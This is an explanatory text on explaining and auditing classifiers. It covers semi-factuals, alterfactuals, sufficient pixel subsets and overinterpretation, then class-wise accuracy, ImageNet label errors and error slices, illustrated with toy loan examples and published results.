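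1. It changes some facts about the input but not the output.
2. It changes few features, ideally one.
3. The change is realistic and concerns something that can change.
4. People find it convincing, although they may have expected a different output.
5. It alters their view of what causes the output.
6. It does not mislead. For example, the output should be stable around the changed input and should not depend on subtle interactions with other features.

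They doubt that any existing method meets all six. The fourth and sixth are also in tension. An income of 49 is closer to the boundary than one of 42, which makes it more convincing but less stable.

Semi-factuals may be more useful to people who got what they wanted. An approved applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 could learn that she would still have got the loan with a debt of 20.

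One early method, by Cummins and Bridge, needs only past cases and their labels. It finds the approved applicant most like the refused one, then looks for another refused applicant who resembles that approved one. If the first search returns an approved applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the second might return a refused applicant with the same income and a debt of 11.

### How far can an image move?

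Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, introduced PIECE, which creates semi-factual images. It needs the network's hidden activations and a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, trained on the same data. For a handwritten 9 that the network labels correctly, it works as follows:

1. Find the class that the network switches to first when a search pushes it away from "9". Suppose this is "4".
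2. Find the activations that would be unusual for a 4, with a probability below 5% among the training images that the network labels "4".
3. Replace them one at a time with their expected values for a 4, most unusual first, wherever this pushes the network towards "4".
4. Stop just before the label flips, and have the generator draw an image that matches the new activations.

One result is a 9 with a wide-open loop. It looks rather like a 4, but the network still labels it "9".

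Kenny and Keane score a semi-factual by how far it is from the original image without crossing the decision boundary, measured as the L1 distance between the two images' pixels. On 60 MNIST digits, PIECE's semi-factuals were significantly further from the originals than those of two other methods. This comparison favoured PIECE because the other two were designed to make small changes, but PIECE also led when all three methods moved equally far inside the network. Its images became less plausible on some measures as they moved further from the originals.

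However, distance alone is a poor measure of a semi-factual's quality. Raising the toy applicant's time at her address from 2 years to 40 is a distance of 38 and leaves her score at 10. Judged by distance, this is a far better semi-factual than the income of 49, but it doesn't show how close she was to getting the loan.

### Why did the output stay the same?

A plain semi-factual does not explain why such a large change leaves the output the same. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, try to add the reason. In their example, a bank lends Mark $20,000, and he learns that it would have lent him even $65,000 because his credit score is good enough. As the loan grows, the loan amount contributes less and less to keeping him in the "accept" class, while his credit score contributes more, although the score stays at 550. Aryal and Keane call this a seesaw pattern.

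The method first uses a genetic algorithm to find realistic inputs that change one feature a lot, change the others little and keep the output the same. It then moves from the original input to each candidate in small steps and measures every feature's contribution with a version of SHAP. It picks the candidate whose changed feature's contribution weakens most steadily, and gives the feature whose contribution rises most steadily as the reason the output stays the same.

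To test whether good semi-factuals generally have this pattern, Aryal and Keane ran eight earlier methods on seven datasets and sampled 10,300 of the best results. The pattern appeared in 9,175 of them, or 89%. Without a figure for arbitrary changes that keep the output, it is hard to say how distinctive this is. The datasets have up to 23 features, and with that many, at least one is likely to rise. The pattern also depends on the model. It cannot occur under the toy rule, because debt contributes the same amount whatever the income.

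In a user test, 15 people read 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two explanations, a plain semi-factual or the same one with a reason. For example, one explanation with a reason was that the bank would have rejected even a much smaller loan because the customer was 57. People chose the version with a reason 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for rejected ones. But none of the options gave a false reason, so people may prefer any explanation with a "because". A second group of 15 saw only plain semi-factuals and preferred the ones that the method rated higher, by similar margins. Those also made larger changes, so people may have noticed only the size of the change.

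### No matter what

In *Alterfactual Explanations*, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) argue that people also need to know which features are irrelevant, which a counterfactual does not show. They define an alterfactual as the input that differs most from the original while keeping the same output and the same distance from the decision boundary.

This definition does not quite capture irrelevance. If the toy applicant's income rises from 40 to 60 and her debt from 15 to 25, her score stays at 10 and her distance from the boundary does not change. The new application satisfies both conditions, although it changes the only two features that matter.

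In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) built the first generator of alterfactuals for a real image classifier, which distinguished ankle boots from sneakers. They trained a GAN to produce realistic images that keep the original's label but differ from it as much as possible. To keep the distance to the decision boundary constant, they fitted a simpler classifier, whose boundary is easy to calculate, to the network's hidden activations. The generated images differed from the originals in features like shoe colour or the width of a boot's shaft, and 96.2% kept their label. The researchers acknowledge that a constant distance does not guarantee that only irrelevant features changed.

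An alterfactual about skin colour would not establish that a system is fair in this respect, although the 2022 paper suggests it would. In the paper's own experiment, participants studied an imaginary AI that called a document forged if it had at most 50 words, or if it had 51 to 150 words and the parchment was light or medium. An alterfactual can change the parchment of a 40-word document from dark to light without changing the output, but for a 100-word document the colour decides the output. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the test on many applicants before calling a feature irrelevant.

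Alterfactuals helped people with different tasks in the two papers' user studies. Among 113 people who studied the imaginary AI, those who saw alterfactuals were better at judging which features mattered but not at predicting its decisions. Among 131 people who studied the shoe classifier, alterfactuals improved predictions but not judgements about features. Mertes and colleagues suggest that those judgements did not improve because people already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker. The first study is weaker because the researchers moved participants who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so assignment to the groups was no longer random.

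### Which part of the input is enough?

An investigator can keep a few features and delete the rest, instead of changing just one. A sufficient subset is a part of the input that alone makes the classifier give the same output. Researchers usually look for a minimal one, from which no feature can be removed without changing the output.

A classifier cannot read half an application, so something has to stand in for the deleted values. For the toy applicant, the answer depends entirely on what that is:

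| Values that replace deleted features | Smallest part that is enough for a refusal |
|---|---|
| Income 0, debt 0 | Nothing |
| Income 50, debt 12 | Her income |
| Income 45, debt 10 | Her debt |
| Income 50, debt 10 | Her income and debt together |

In the first row, the lender would refuse a blank application, so the applicant's own data explain nothing. The strictest approach, which formal counterfactuals also take, requires the same output for every possible value of the deleted features. Her income and debt are then both necessary, and only her years at the address can be deleted.

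Ribeiro and colleagues, who had introduced LIME, proposed a compromise called anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that is true of the input and that keeps the output the same with at least a stated probability, such as 95%, when everything else varies at random. This probability is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. Suppose that incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 and debts of 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 and 20 occur equally often in every combination:

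| Rule | Precision (share refused) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Debt is at least 15 | 73% | 60% |
| Income is at most 40 | 93% | 60% |
| Income is at most 40 and debt is at least 15 | 100% | 36% |

If the required precision is 90%, "your income is at most 40" is an anchor. Requiring 95% takes the longer rule, which covers fewer people. The search builds rules one condition at a time and queries the classifier on random samples until the estimates of their precision are reliable enough, so it needs only the classifier's labels. But the precision depends on where the samples come from. If everyone had a debt of 5 or 10, the lender would refuse only half of the people with incomes of 20, 30 or 40.

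### Finding the pixels that are enough

For images, deletion means covering pixels with a mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a value m between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept) and set up two searches, where f is the classifier's score for the masked image:

- deletion: minimise λ × Σ(1 − m) + f, to find the smallest region whose removal destroys the score
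- preservation: minimise λ × Σm − f, to find the smallest region that keeps the score high

The deleted region becomes a constant colour, random noise or a blur. The search follows gradients.

Most of the paper's experiments use deletion. One mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" covered the spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and covering the spoon by hand lowered the score more than covering the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars.

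Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, point out that one image can have several sufficient subsets. Their tool, MultEx, looks for them using labels alone:

1. Divide the image into four random parts, mask every combination of them and record which combinations keep the label. Subdivide the useful parts and repeat. After many rounds with different divisions, each pixel has a score for how much it contributed.
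2. Uncover a small circle at a random place. If the label does not return, enlarge the circle, then move it towards pixels with higher scores.
3. When the label returns, remove the pixels in the circle that are not needed.
4. Repeat from other starting points and keep the subsets that overlap least.

The subsets averaged about 8% of the image. For ResNet50, a common image classifier, MultEx found at least two non-overlapping subsets in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet images. The share fell to 48% when the subsets also had to keep 90% of the original confidence.

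In one tennis photograph, two of the subsets included part of the racket. A third consisted of part of the player's shorts, and ResNet50 labelled it "racket" with slightly more confidence than the other two (0.25 against about 0.23). A tool that returned only one subset could easily have missed the shorts. Still, no search is guaranteed to list every subset. For a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green, an all-green image of 20 pixels has 184,756 minimal sufficient subsets.

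How much can change also depends on what counts as "the same output". Chockler and colleagues require only that the original class still comes first, even at a confidence of 0.25. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) requires at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred.

### Overinterpretation

The pixels that are enough for a classifier may mean nothing to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by repeatedly masking the one whose loss lowered the network's confidence least. They kept the last 5% and replaced the others with the average colour of the dataset. The networks had trained only on full images:

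| | Full images | Best 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. Only four people took part, each with 100 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently, but the gap in accuracy between people and networks is far too large for this to matter much. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in a region that contains nothing meaningful.

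On ImageNet, 9% of an image's pixels were enough on average for the Inception v3 network to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table in an image of a pizza, and in the sky in an image of a traffic light.

To test whether these pixels carry real information about the class, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the best 5% of pixels. These networks labelled 92% to 95% of the reduced test images correctly, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. The researchers conclude that the patterns are genuine regularities in the dataset. But the first network chose the pixels that best supported its own prediction, so their positions may reveal that prediction even if their colours do not. A new network could then learn to classify the images from the positions alone.

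### Are masked images a fair test?

An image with 95% of its pixels missing is unlike anything the network saw in training. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, acknowledge that nearly every masked image in their experiments has this problem. The remaining pixels are enough when everything else is blank, but the network may not have relied on them when it classified the full photograph. Similarly, the toy lender's refusal of a blank application does not explain why it refused this applicant.

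Kelly and colleagues compared 15 ImageNet classifiers and found that the average sufficient subset ranged from 5% to 25% of the image. Large modern networks needed the fewest pixels. The researchers say these networks may not use most of the image, or may only work better with blank areas. The position of the subsets also varied between networks. The average overlap between subsets from the best networks of each type was 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical.

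Studies disagree even on how subset size relates to error. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images, whereas Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger ones. This may be because Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only the same top class. Until someone resolves this, subset size is not a reliable sign of a mistake.

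A search for the best mask makes the problem worse, because it can find masks that work only because the network reacts oddly to unnatural images. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks was supposed to delete a pole but instead added sharp shapes to the sky. They propose building the mask from a coarse, smooth grid, so that it cannot contain fine patterns, and shifting it slightly at random during the search, so that it cannot depend on exact positions. They also tested simplified versions of their masks on 5,000 images with all three kinds of filling, and the scores fell quickly with each. A result that holds for several fillings is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

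Filling the gap with a generative model makes the image more natural, but the generator may restore the missing object. Another option is to train the classifier on incomplete images. Carter and colleagues randomly removed 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images but rose from 75% to 80% on images with noise, blur and other damage, and the sufficient subsets grew. Averaging several networks also enlarged the subsets. Both remedies change the classifier, so they help a developer who wants a better model but not an auditor who has to explain the existing one. Training with 20% of the pixels missing also may not prepare a classifier for images missing 95%.

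Pixels chosen for one network can also be tested on a second. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, one ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of its own reduced images, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way, correctly labelled only 25.8% of them. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a smaller loss. The best 10% of pixels for one network kept 58.8% of its probability for the class, and 53.6% on another network. But a random choice of pixels kept 43.9% on that second network, so careful selection gained only about ten percentage points.

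### When the output should have changed

PIECE's 9 with an open loop is still a 9, but if the loop opens further, people will read the digit as a 4. A network that still labels it "9" is wrong, yet a search that rewards distance would score the image highly as a semi-factual. Failing to change the output when the true class changes is called excessive invariance.

Jacobsen and co-workers showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that they could alter the class-relevant content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this to the standard training objective, which does not require a network to use every feature relevant to the class. Sufficient subsets suggest where to look for such faults. If part of a player's shorts is enough for a network to assign the label "racket", an investigator can edit the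 racket out of the photograph and check whether the label stays.

Making a classifier robust to small changes can make excessive invariance worse. Suppose applicants with a debt of 15 repay their loans only if their income is at least 50, and a lender requires that changing an applicant's income by 5 or less never flips the decision. If the lender correctly refuses an applicant with an income of 48, it must also refuse one with an income of 51, who would have repaid.

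Tramèr and co-workers showed the same conflict on images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They changed images by amounts within a classifier's certified radius, yet people said that the class had changed. The certificate correctly guaranteed that the classifier's output would stay the same, so the classifier was bound to get these images wrong. A limit on pixel changes doesn't distinguish random specks from a new pen stroke that alters the pixels by the same amount, although only the stroke can turn one digit into another.

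## Which classes does the classifier handle badly?

Studying single inputs doesn't show where the classifier fails most often, but an auditor with labelled test data can find out by measuring its accuracy on each class separately. Interpreting a low figure is harder, because accuracy on a small sample varies by chance and the labels are sometimes wrong.

### How an average hides a failing class

Class-wise accuracy is the share of a single class's examples that the classifier labels correctly. Some papers call it recall. A confusion matrix also shows where the errors go, with a row for each true class and a column for each label the classifier can give. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict how 1,000 borrowers will repay:

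| What happened | Predicted: repays | Predicted: pays late | Predicted: defaults | Class-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid (900) | 880 | 18 | 2 | 97.8% |
| Paid late (80) | 30 | 48 | 2 | 60% |
| Defaulted (20) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10% |

The model classifies 930 borrowers (93%) correctly, but it identifies only 2 of the 20 who default. Of the 6 borrowers it predicted would default, shown in the last column of predictions, 4 did not.

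Defaulters are rare in this example, but overall accuracy can also hide a failing class when all classes are equally common. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. A classifier could get every photograph in ten classes wrong and still score 99% if it got all the others right.

The worst-k average makes such classes visible. It is the mean class-wise accuracy of the k classes with the lowest values:

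worst-k = (1/k) × (sum of the k lowest class-wise accuracies)

For the lender's model, worst-1 is 10% and worst-2 is 35%. Another option is the harmonic mean of all three class-wise accuracies, which a single very low value pulls down sharply. Here it is 24%, while the ordinary mean is 56%.

### CLIP's worst classes

CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. It converts both into embeddings, so that cosine similarity can measure how well a text fits an image. A developer can use CLIP as a classifier without any training images by writing a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra". CLIP's label is the class whose prompt is most similar to the image.

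Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, looked behind CLIP's average on ImageNet. These are their results for the smaller of two versions:

| Prompts | Overall accuracy | Worst 10 classes | Worst 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 64.1% | 0% | 14.7% |
| "A photo of a ..." | 66.8% | 3.2% | 20.9% |
| Many templates combined | 68.2% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
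| CPE, the researchers' own method | 67.7% | 5.2% | 24.0% |

With class names alone, CLIP got every image wrong in ten classes. The larger version reached 71.6% accuracy overall but averaged 0.6% on its ten worst classes. Combining many templates, instead of using only "A photo of a ...", raised overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points but lowered average accuracy on the ten worst classes from 3.2% to 1.2%.

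### Ranking classes without labels

Labelling test data is expensive, so Shao and colleagues looked for a way to find weak classes from CLIP's similarity scores. They call their measure the class-wise matching margin. With labelled images, it works as follows:

1. Take the images of one class and compute each image's similarity to every class's prompt.
2. Average over the images, which gives one number for each prompt.
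3. From the average for the correct prompt, subtract the highest average for any other prompt.

marginᵢ = Hᵢᵢ − max Hᵢⱼ (over all j other than i)

Hᵢⱼ is the average similarity between images of class i and the prompt for class j. Suppose photographs of polecats have an average similarity of 0.26 to the polecat prompt, 0.28 to the mink prompt and 0.19 to the zebra prompt. The margin is 0.26 − 0.28 = −0.02, so CLIP probably labels many polecats as minks.

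This calculation needs a score for every class. Labels alone would show that CLIP classified a polecat as a mink, but not whether the two scores were close. Two classes with 0% accuracy can have very different margins.

The averaging can also hide errors. Suppose a class has two images, each with a similarity of 0.25 to the correct prompt. The first has a similarity of 0.27 to "mink" and 0.20 to "weasel", and the second has the reverse. CLIP gets both wrong, but the averages for "mink" and "weasel" are both 0.235, so the margin is still positive, at +0.015.

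When correct labels aren't available, the method uses CLIP's own predictions. An image then counts as a polecat if CLIP labels it a polecat. CLIP chooses the class whose prompt is most similar to the image, so the margin can never be negative. It shows how narrowly CLIP chose a class, not how often CLIP was right.

The substitution works worst for the classes with the lowest accuracy, which are the ones an auditor most needs to find. If CLIP's accuracy on polecats is 0%, the group of images it labels "polecat" contains no polecats. Any images in the group show other animals, so the average margin describes those animals instead. If CLIP never predicts "polecat", the group is empty and has no average margin, so an auditor would need an extra rule, such as ranking empty groups as the worst.

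She could also count the predictions. If she knows that the data contain 50 polecats and the classifier outputs "polecat" only 5 times, it can have recognised at most 5 of them, so its accuracy on polecats is at most 10%. She doesn't need scores or the correct label for any particular image to work this out.

Shao and colleagues compared over 200 prompt templates on eight datasets. Templates with higher margins for their worst classes generally had higher worst-class accuracy. This is good evidence that the margin can be used to compare templates, but the study did not directly test whether it identifies the right classes.

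The CPE method gives some indirect evidence that margins can be used to find badly handled classes. It takes the 10% of classes with the lowest margins, gets descriptions of them from the language model GPT-3 and adds these to the prompts. It also favours templates with better margins. Without the descriptions, the average accuracy on the ten worst classes was only 1.6%, so the descriptions account for most of the gain. Describing more than about 30% of the classes brought no further improvement, which suggests that many of the classes that need help do have low margins. But the final gain is small, since an average of 5.2% over ten classes is 26 correct images out of 500.

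Other methods without labels estimate accuracy for a whole dataset. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) trains a simple model to predict from a classifier's scores whether each answer is correct. It then applies this model to a user's unlabelled data and tests statistically whether accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen margin. On satellite images, this detected every drop of more than 3 percentage points. The method still needs some labelled data from the original source, and its estimates may be unreliable on data that differ from that source. Applying it class by class would have the same problem as the matching margin, because without labels an auditor can only group images by predicted class.

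### How much can 50 images show?

Class-wise accuracy on ImageNet depends on only 50 images per class. If a classifier gets 30 of them right, its accuracy on the class is 60%, but its accuracy on all such images could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of images and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

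If a classifier gets 30 of 50 images in a class right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that class runs from about 46% to 72%, and if it gets none right, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%. Chance therefore cannot explain why CLIP scored 0% on ten classes when its average was 64%, but 50 images per class are too few to rank those ten classes against one another.

Chance matters more when we pick the lowest of many results. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 1,000 classes, and we test it on 50 images per class. On average it gets 40 images right in a class, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The chance that it gets 30 or fewer right in any one class is about 0.09%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 1,000 classes is 61%. The lowest observed accuracy would be near 60%, and the ten lowest would average about 64%, even though no class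 is harder than the others.

An auditor should therefore use one set of images to find suspicious classes and a fresh set to measure them. In the example, the class that scored 60% would probably score about 80% on the fresh set. She needs about 370 fresh images of the class to measure an accuracy near 60% to within 5 percentage points.

### When the labels are wrong

Fresh images do not help if people label them with the same mistakes. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 wildlife experts to check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals. The experts found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, although ties between them counted in favour of the original label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half of the labels were wrong:

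| Class | Wrong labels | What many of the wrong images show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |

The original annotators were members of the public who worked from image search results. Black-footed ferrets are endangered and nocturnal, so a search mostly returned pet ferrets. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox.

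A perfect classifier would score only 2% on black-footed ferrets, because 98% of the test images with that label are mislabeled. A classifier that had learned the same mistake from its training data could score much higher by labeling domestic ferrets as black-footed ferrets. Class-wise accuracy can therefore be higher for a classifier that repeats labeling errors than for one that is correct.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) has since relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and under the new labels a prediction is correct if it matches any of these objects. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with the new labels. The accuracy of EVA-02, a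 classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, hardly changed, from 91.3% to 91.4%.

The two models also differed on the 2,763 images whose original label was replaced with a single correct one. GPT-5.4 got 46% of these right and EVA-02 got 36%, although EVA-02 is much more accurate overall. A likely reason is that EVA-02 learned some of the labelling mistakes.

The new labels are also imperfect. Seven trained annotators who were not wildlife experts produced them. The annotators saw suggestions from AI models, which may have influenced their choices. In an earlier review of difficult images, annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer about half the time, either instead of their own label or alongside it.

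### Do newer models still have failing classes?

Later models similar to CLIP have much higher average accuracy. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) measured 77% accuracy on ImageNet for a large version of CLIP and 85% for SigLIP 2, a 2025 model from Google. But SigLIP 2's accuracy on a single class could depend heavily on the prompt. For polecats, it was 84% with the template "a origami polecat" and at most 52% with the other templates, although none of the images show origami.

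Only 16 of the 50 images labelled "polecat" show one. With the origami prompt, SigLIP 2 matched the label on 42 of the 50, so at least 26 of the answers counted as correct were for images of other animals. A developer who chose the prompt with the highest accuracy on this class would have picked the one that best reproduced the labelling errors.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared models on four classes from the weasel family, using the original labels and labels corrected by an expert. The first four models in the table are general-purpose language models that accept images. They received a list of all 1,000 class names and had to choose one. Each cell gives the class-wise accuracy with the original labels, then with the corrected ones:

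| Model | Weasel | Mink | Polecat | Domestic ferret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 40%, 77% | 60%, 65% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 30%, 65% | 32%, 38% | 0%, 0% | 92%, 100% |
| Qwen3-VL | 36%, 77% | 72%, 80% | 0%, 4% | 42%, 43% |
| GPT-4o | 46%, 100% | 94%, 95% | 10%, 18% | 92%, 100% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 44%, 100% | 94%, 98% | 34%, 79% | 78%, 91% |
| EVA-02 | 52%, 100% | 96%, 100% | 60%, 82% | 74%, 60% |

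In the weasel column, wrong labels made GPT-4o seem to miss more than half of the animals, although it recognised all of them. Its failure in the polecat column is real. Even with corrected labels, it recognised only 5 of 28 polecats, while EVA-02 recognised 23. Qwen3-VL recognised just one, although its accuracy was 64% on 31,250 images from 625 other classes, measured with the original labels. This is very close to CLIP's average in 2023, and despite this average, one class again had an accuracy of 0%.

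The researchers picked these classes because they were known to be difficult, so the results do not show how many other classes are handled badly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better on polecats.

The way an auditor submits images can also distort the results. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images at a time. Its accuracy against the original labels was 76% when each batch mixed classes and 86% when all ten images came from the same class, because the model tended to give the whole batch one label. An auditor who submits batches from one class at a time would therefore get inflated figures.

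### Similar classes and robust training

The polecat is the ancestor of the domestic ferret, and even experts find the two hard to tell apart. Similarity between classes also explains weak classes in simpler datasets. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracy. The confusion matrix was nearly symmetric, so the networks labelled cats as dogs about as often as they labelled dogs as cats. In CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 broader categories, the networks often confused different kinds of people with one another but almost never with reptiles.

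Benz and colleagues found that different network designs had trouble with the same classes. For each network, they listed how far the accuracy on each class was above or below the network's average, then compared the lists. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity between lists was always above 0.88. They conclude that the weak classes come from the data and not from the network's design. However, all of these networks learned from the same labels, so shared labelling errors could produce the same pattern. Kisel and colleagues found that, even with corrected labels, the classes that general-purpose language models got wrong differed much more from those that image classifiers got wrong. The weak classes therefore depend partly on how a model learned.

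Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, widens the gaps between classes. Benz and colleagues compared it with standard training on CIFAR-10. They also tried to narrow the gaps by adjusting how much each class's errors counted. After each pass through the training data, they raised the weight of classes below the average by 0.05 and lowered the weight of those above it by the same amount:

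| Training and test | Average accuracy | Worst class, points below average | Average with reweighting | Worst class with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ordinary images | 92.9% | about 9 | 91.1% | less than 3 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 78.9% | about 30 | 75% | about 10 |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 48.8% | more than 30 | 40.2% | about 15 |

One robust network withstands attacks on 48.8% of images but on fewer than 19% of cat images, a gap that a developer who reports only the average may not notice. Reweighting raised the figure for cats by about 7 percentage points but lowered the average by 8.6 points.

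The researchers also tried giving one class a fixed weight, as a developer of a self-driving car might for pedestrians. When cats counted 100 times as much as other classes, accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%, with an average of about 57% on the other nine classes. A network can get high accuracy on cats by labelling many other animals as cats, so an auditor should also check the cat column of the confusion matrix.

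### Is there too little data, or is the class hard?

A classifier can also do badly on a class because it saw too few examples of it. Even when every class has the same number of images, a group within a class can be rare. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 62% of the validation images in ImageNet's "jay" class show the blue jay, one of 49 species. A classifier could do well on the class as a whole and badly on the other 48 species. Slice discovery methods look for such groups.

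Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, developed a way to separate scarce data from other causes of difficulty. It needs labelled data but not the classifier itself:

1. Use a model such as CLIP to convert every image into an embedding.
2. For each class, train a small autoencoder on that class's embeddings. It learns to compress and reconstruct them.
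3. Reconstruct each image's embedding with every class's autoencoder and measure the errors.
4. Divide the error from the image's own class by the smallest error from any other class.

A ratio of 0.5 means the image fits its own class twice as well as the next best one. A ratio above 1 means another class fits better, so the image may be ambiguous or have the wrong label. Like the criticisms that MMD-critic selects, these images are good ones to check by hand first.

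Across 19 datasets, the average ratio had a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of the best published error rate. The correlation rose to 0.78 without one outlier, a dataset of flowers. To estimate the effect of scarce data, the researchers trained the autoencoders on increasing numbers of images per class and fitted a curve to the average ratio. If the curve is still falling, more data should make the task easier. If it has levelled off at a high value, the classes probably overlap or many labels are wrong.

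The method is fast, and 100 images per class are often enough. But these tests compared whole datasets, so they are weaker evidence that it ranks classes correctly within a single dataset. The ratio also depends on the embeddings. If CLIP represents polecats and ferrets almost identically, both classes will look hard, even if the classifier being audited can tell them apart.

### Which errors are the model's fault?

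Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, built a program that sorts a classifier's errors by their likely cause. It tries the following explanations in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. The predicted class means the same as the label or includes it, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
2. The image also shows the predicted object, such as a barn behind an ox.
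3. The predicted and correct classes belong to the same group of similar classes, such as the cornet and the French horn. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. The image shows something outside ImageNet's classes, and the prediction is the closest available class.
5. The image is an unusual example of its class, according to an earlier panel of experts.
6. The predicted object often appears together with the correct one, such as "ski" for an image of a ski mask that shows no skis.

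The program accepts a prediction as correct if it fits either of the first two explanations. It counts an error as a model failure only if none of the six explanations fits.

The researchers ran it on 962 models. Objects missing from the original labels explained up to 60% of apparent errors. Confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on living things and up to 50% of those on man-made objects. For the best models, objects that often appear together explained up to 15% of errors on man-made objects. More accurate models made fewer errors, and a smaller share of their failures was unexplained.

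These shares depend on how reliably the program identifies the causes. Peychev and colleagues compared it with the expert panel on 378 errors of one large model. The program found no explanation for 62 errors that the experts had explained, and it agreed with them on 73% of the rest. Agreement was good for similar classes, at 192 of 242 errors. The program's figures for objects appearing together are much less reliable, because it identified this cause in only 7 of the 52 errors that the experts attributed to it.

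Peychev and colleagues treat confusion between similar classes as a minor error, which is reasonable when comparing hundreds of models. But the error would matter to a conservationist using a classifier to count black-footed ferrets if it gave that label to pet ferrets.

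## Which groups inside a class does it fail on?

Class-wise accuracy is also an average, so it can hide a failing group just as overall accuracy can hide a failing class. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known classifier that was much worse at recognising collapsed lungs when there was no drain. Patients without a drain are the ones who still need a diagnosis, and accuracy on the whole "collapsed lung" class does not show how often the classifier misses them.

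### What counts as an error slice?

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as "X-rays without a chest drain". An error slice is one on which the classifier does much worse than usual. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measure this with the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the class − accuracy on the group

They use a threshold of 20 percentage points. In the lending example, the model correctly predicted repayment for 880 of the 900 borrowers who repaid, or 97.8%. Suppose that 30 of the 900 were farmers and the model got 18 of them right. Its accuracy on farmers is 60%, so the gap is 37.8 points.

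The group needs a describable property because any set made up only of errors has an accuracy of 0%. Grouping the 20 misclassified borrowers together would give the largest possible accuracy gap, but the lender would learn nothing from it.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives three common causes of error slices. The group may be rare in the training data, many of its training labels may be wrong, or the classifier may rely on something that usually accompanies the class, such as the drain.

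### Searching known attributes

If the lender has recorded each borrower's occupation, region and so on, an auditor can compute the gap for every value. Combinations of values are harder to check because there are so many. Twenty attributes with four values each define 80 groups, but combining three attributes at a time gives 72,960.

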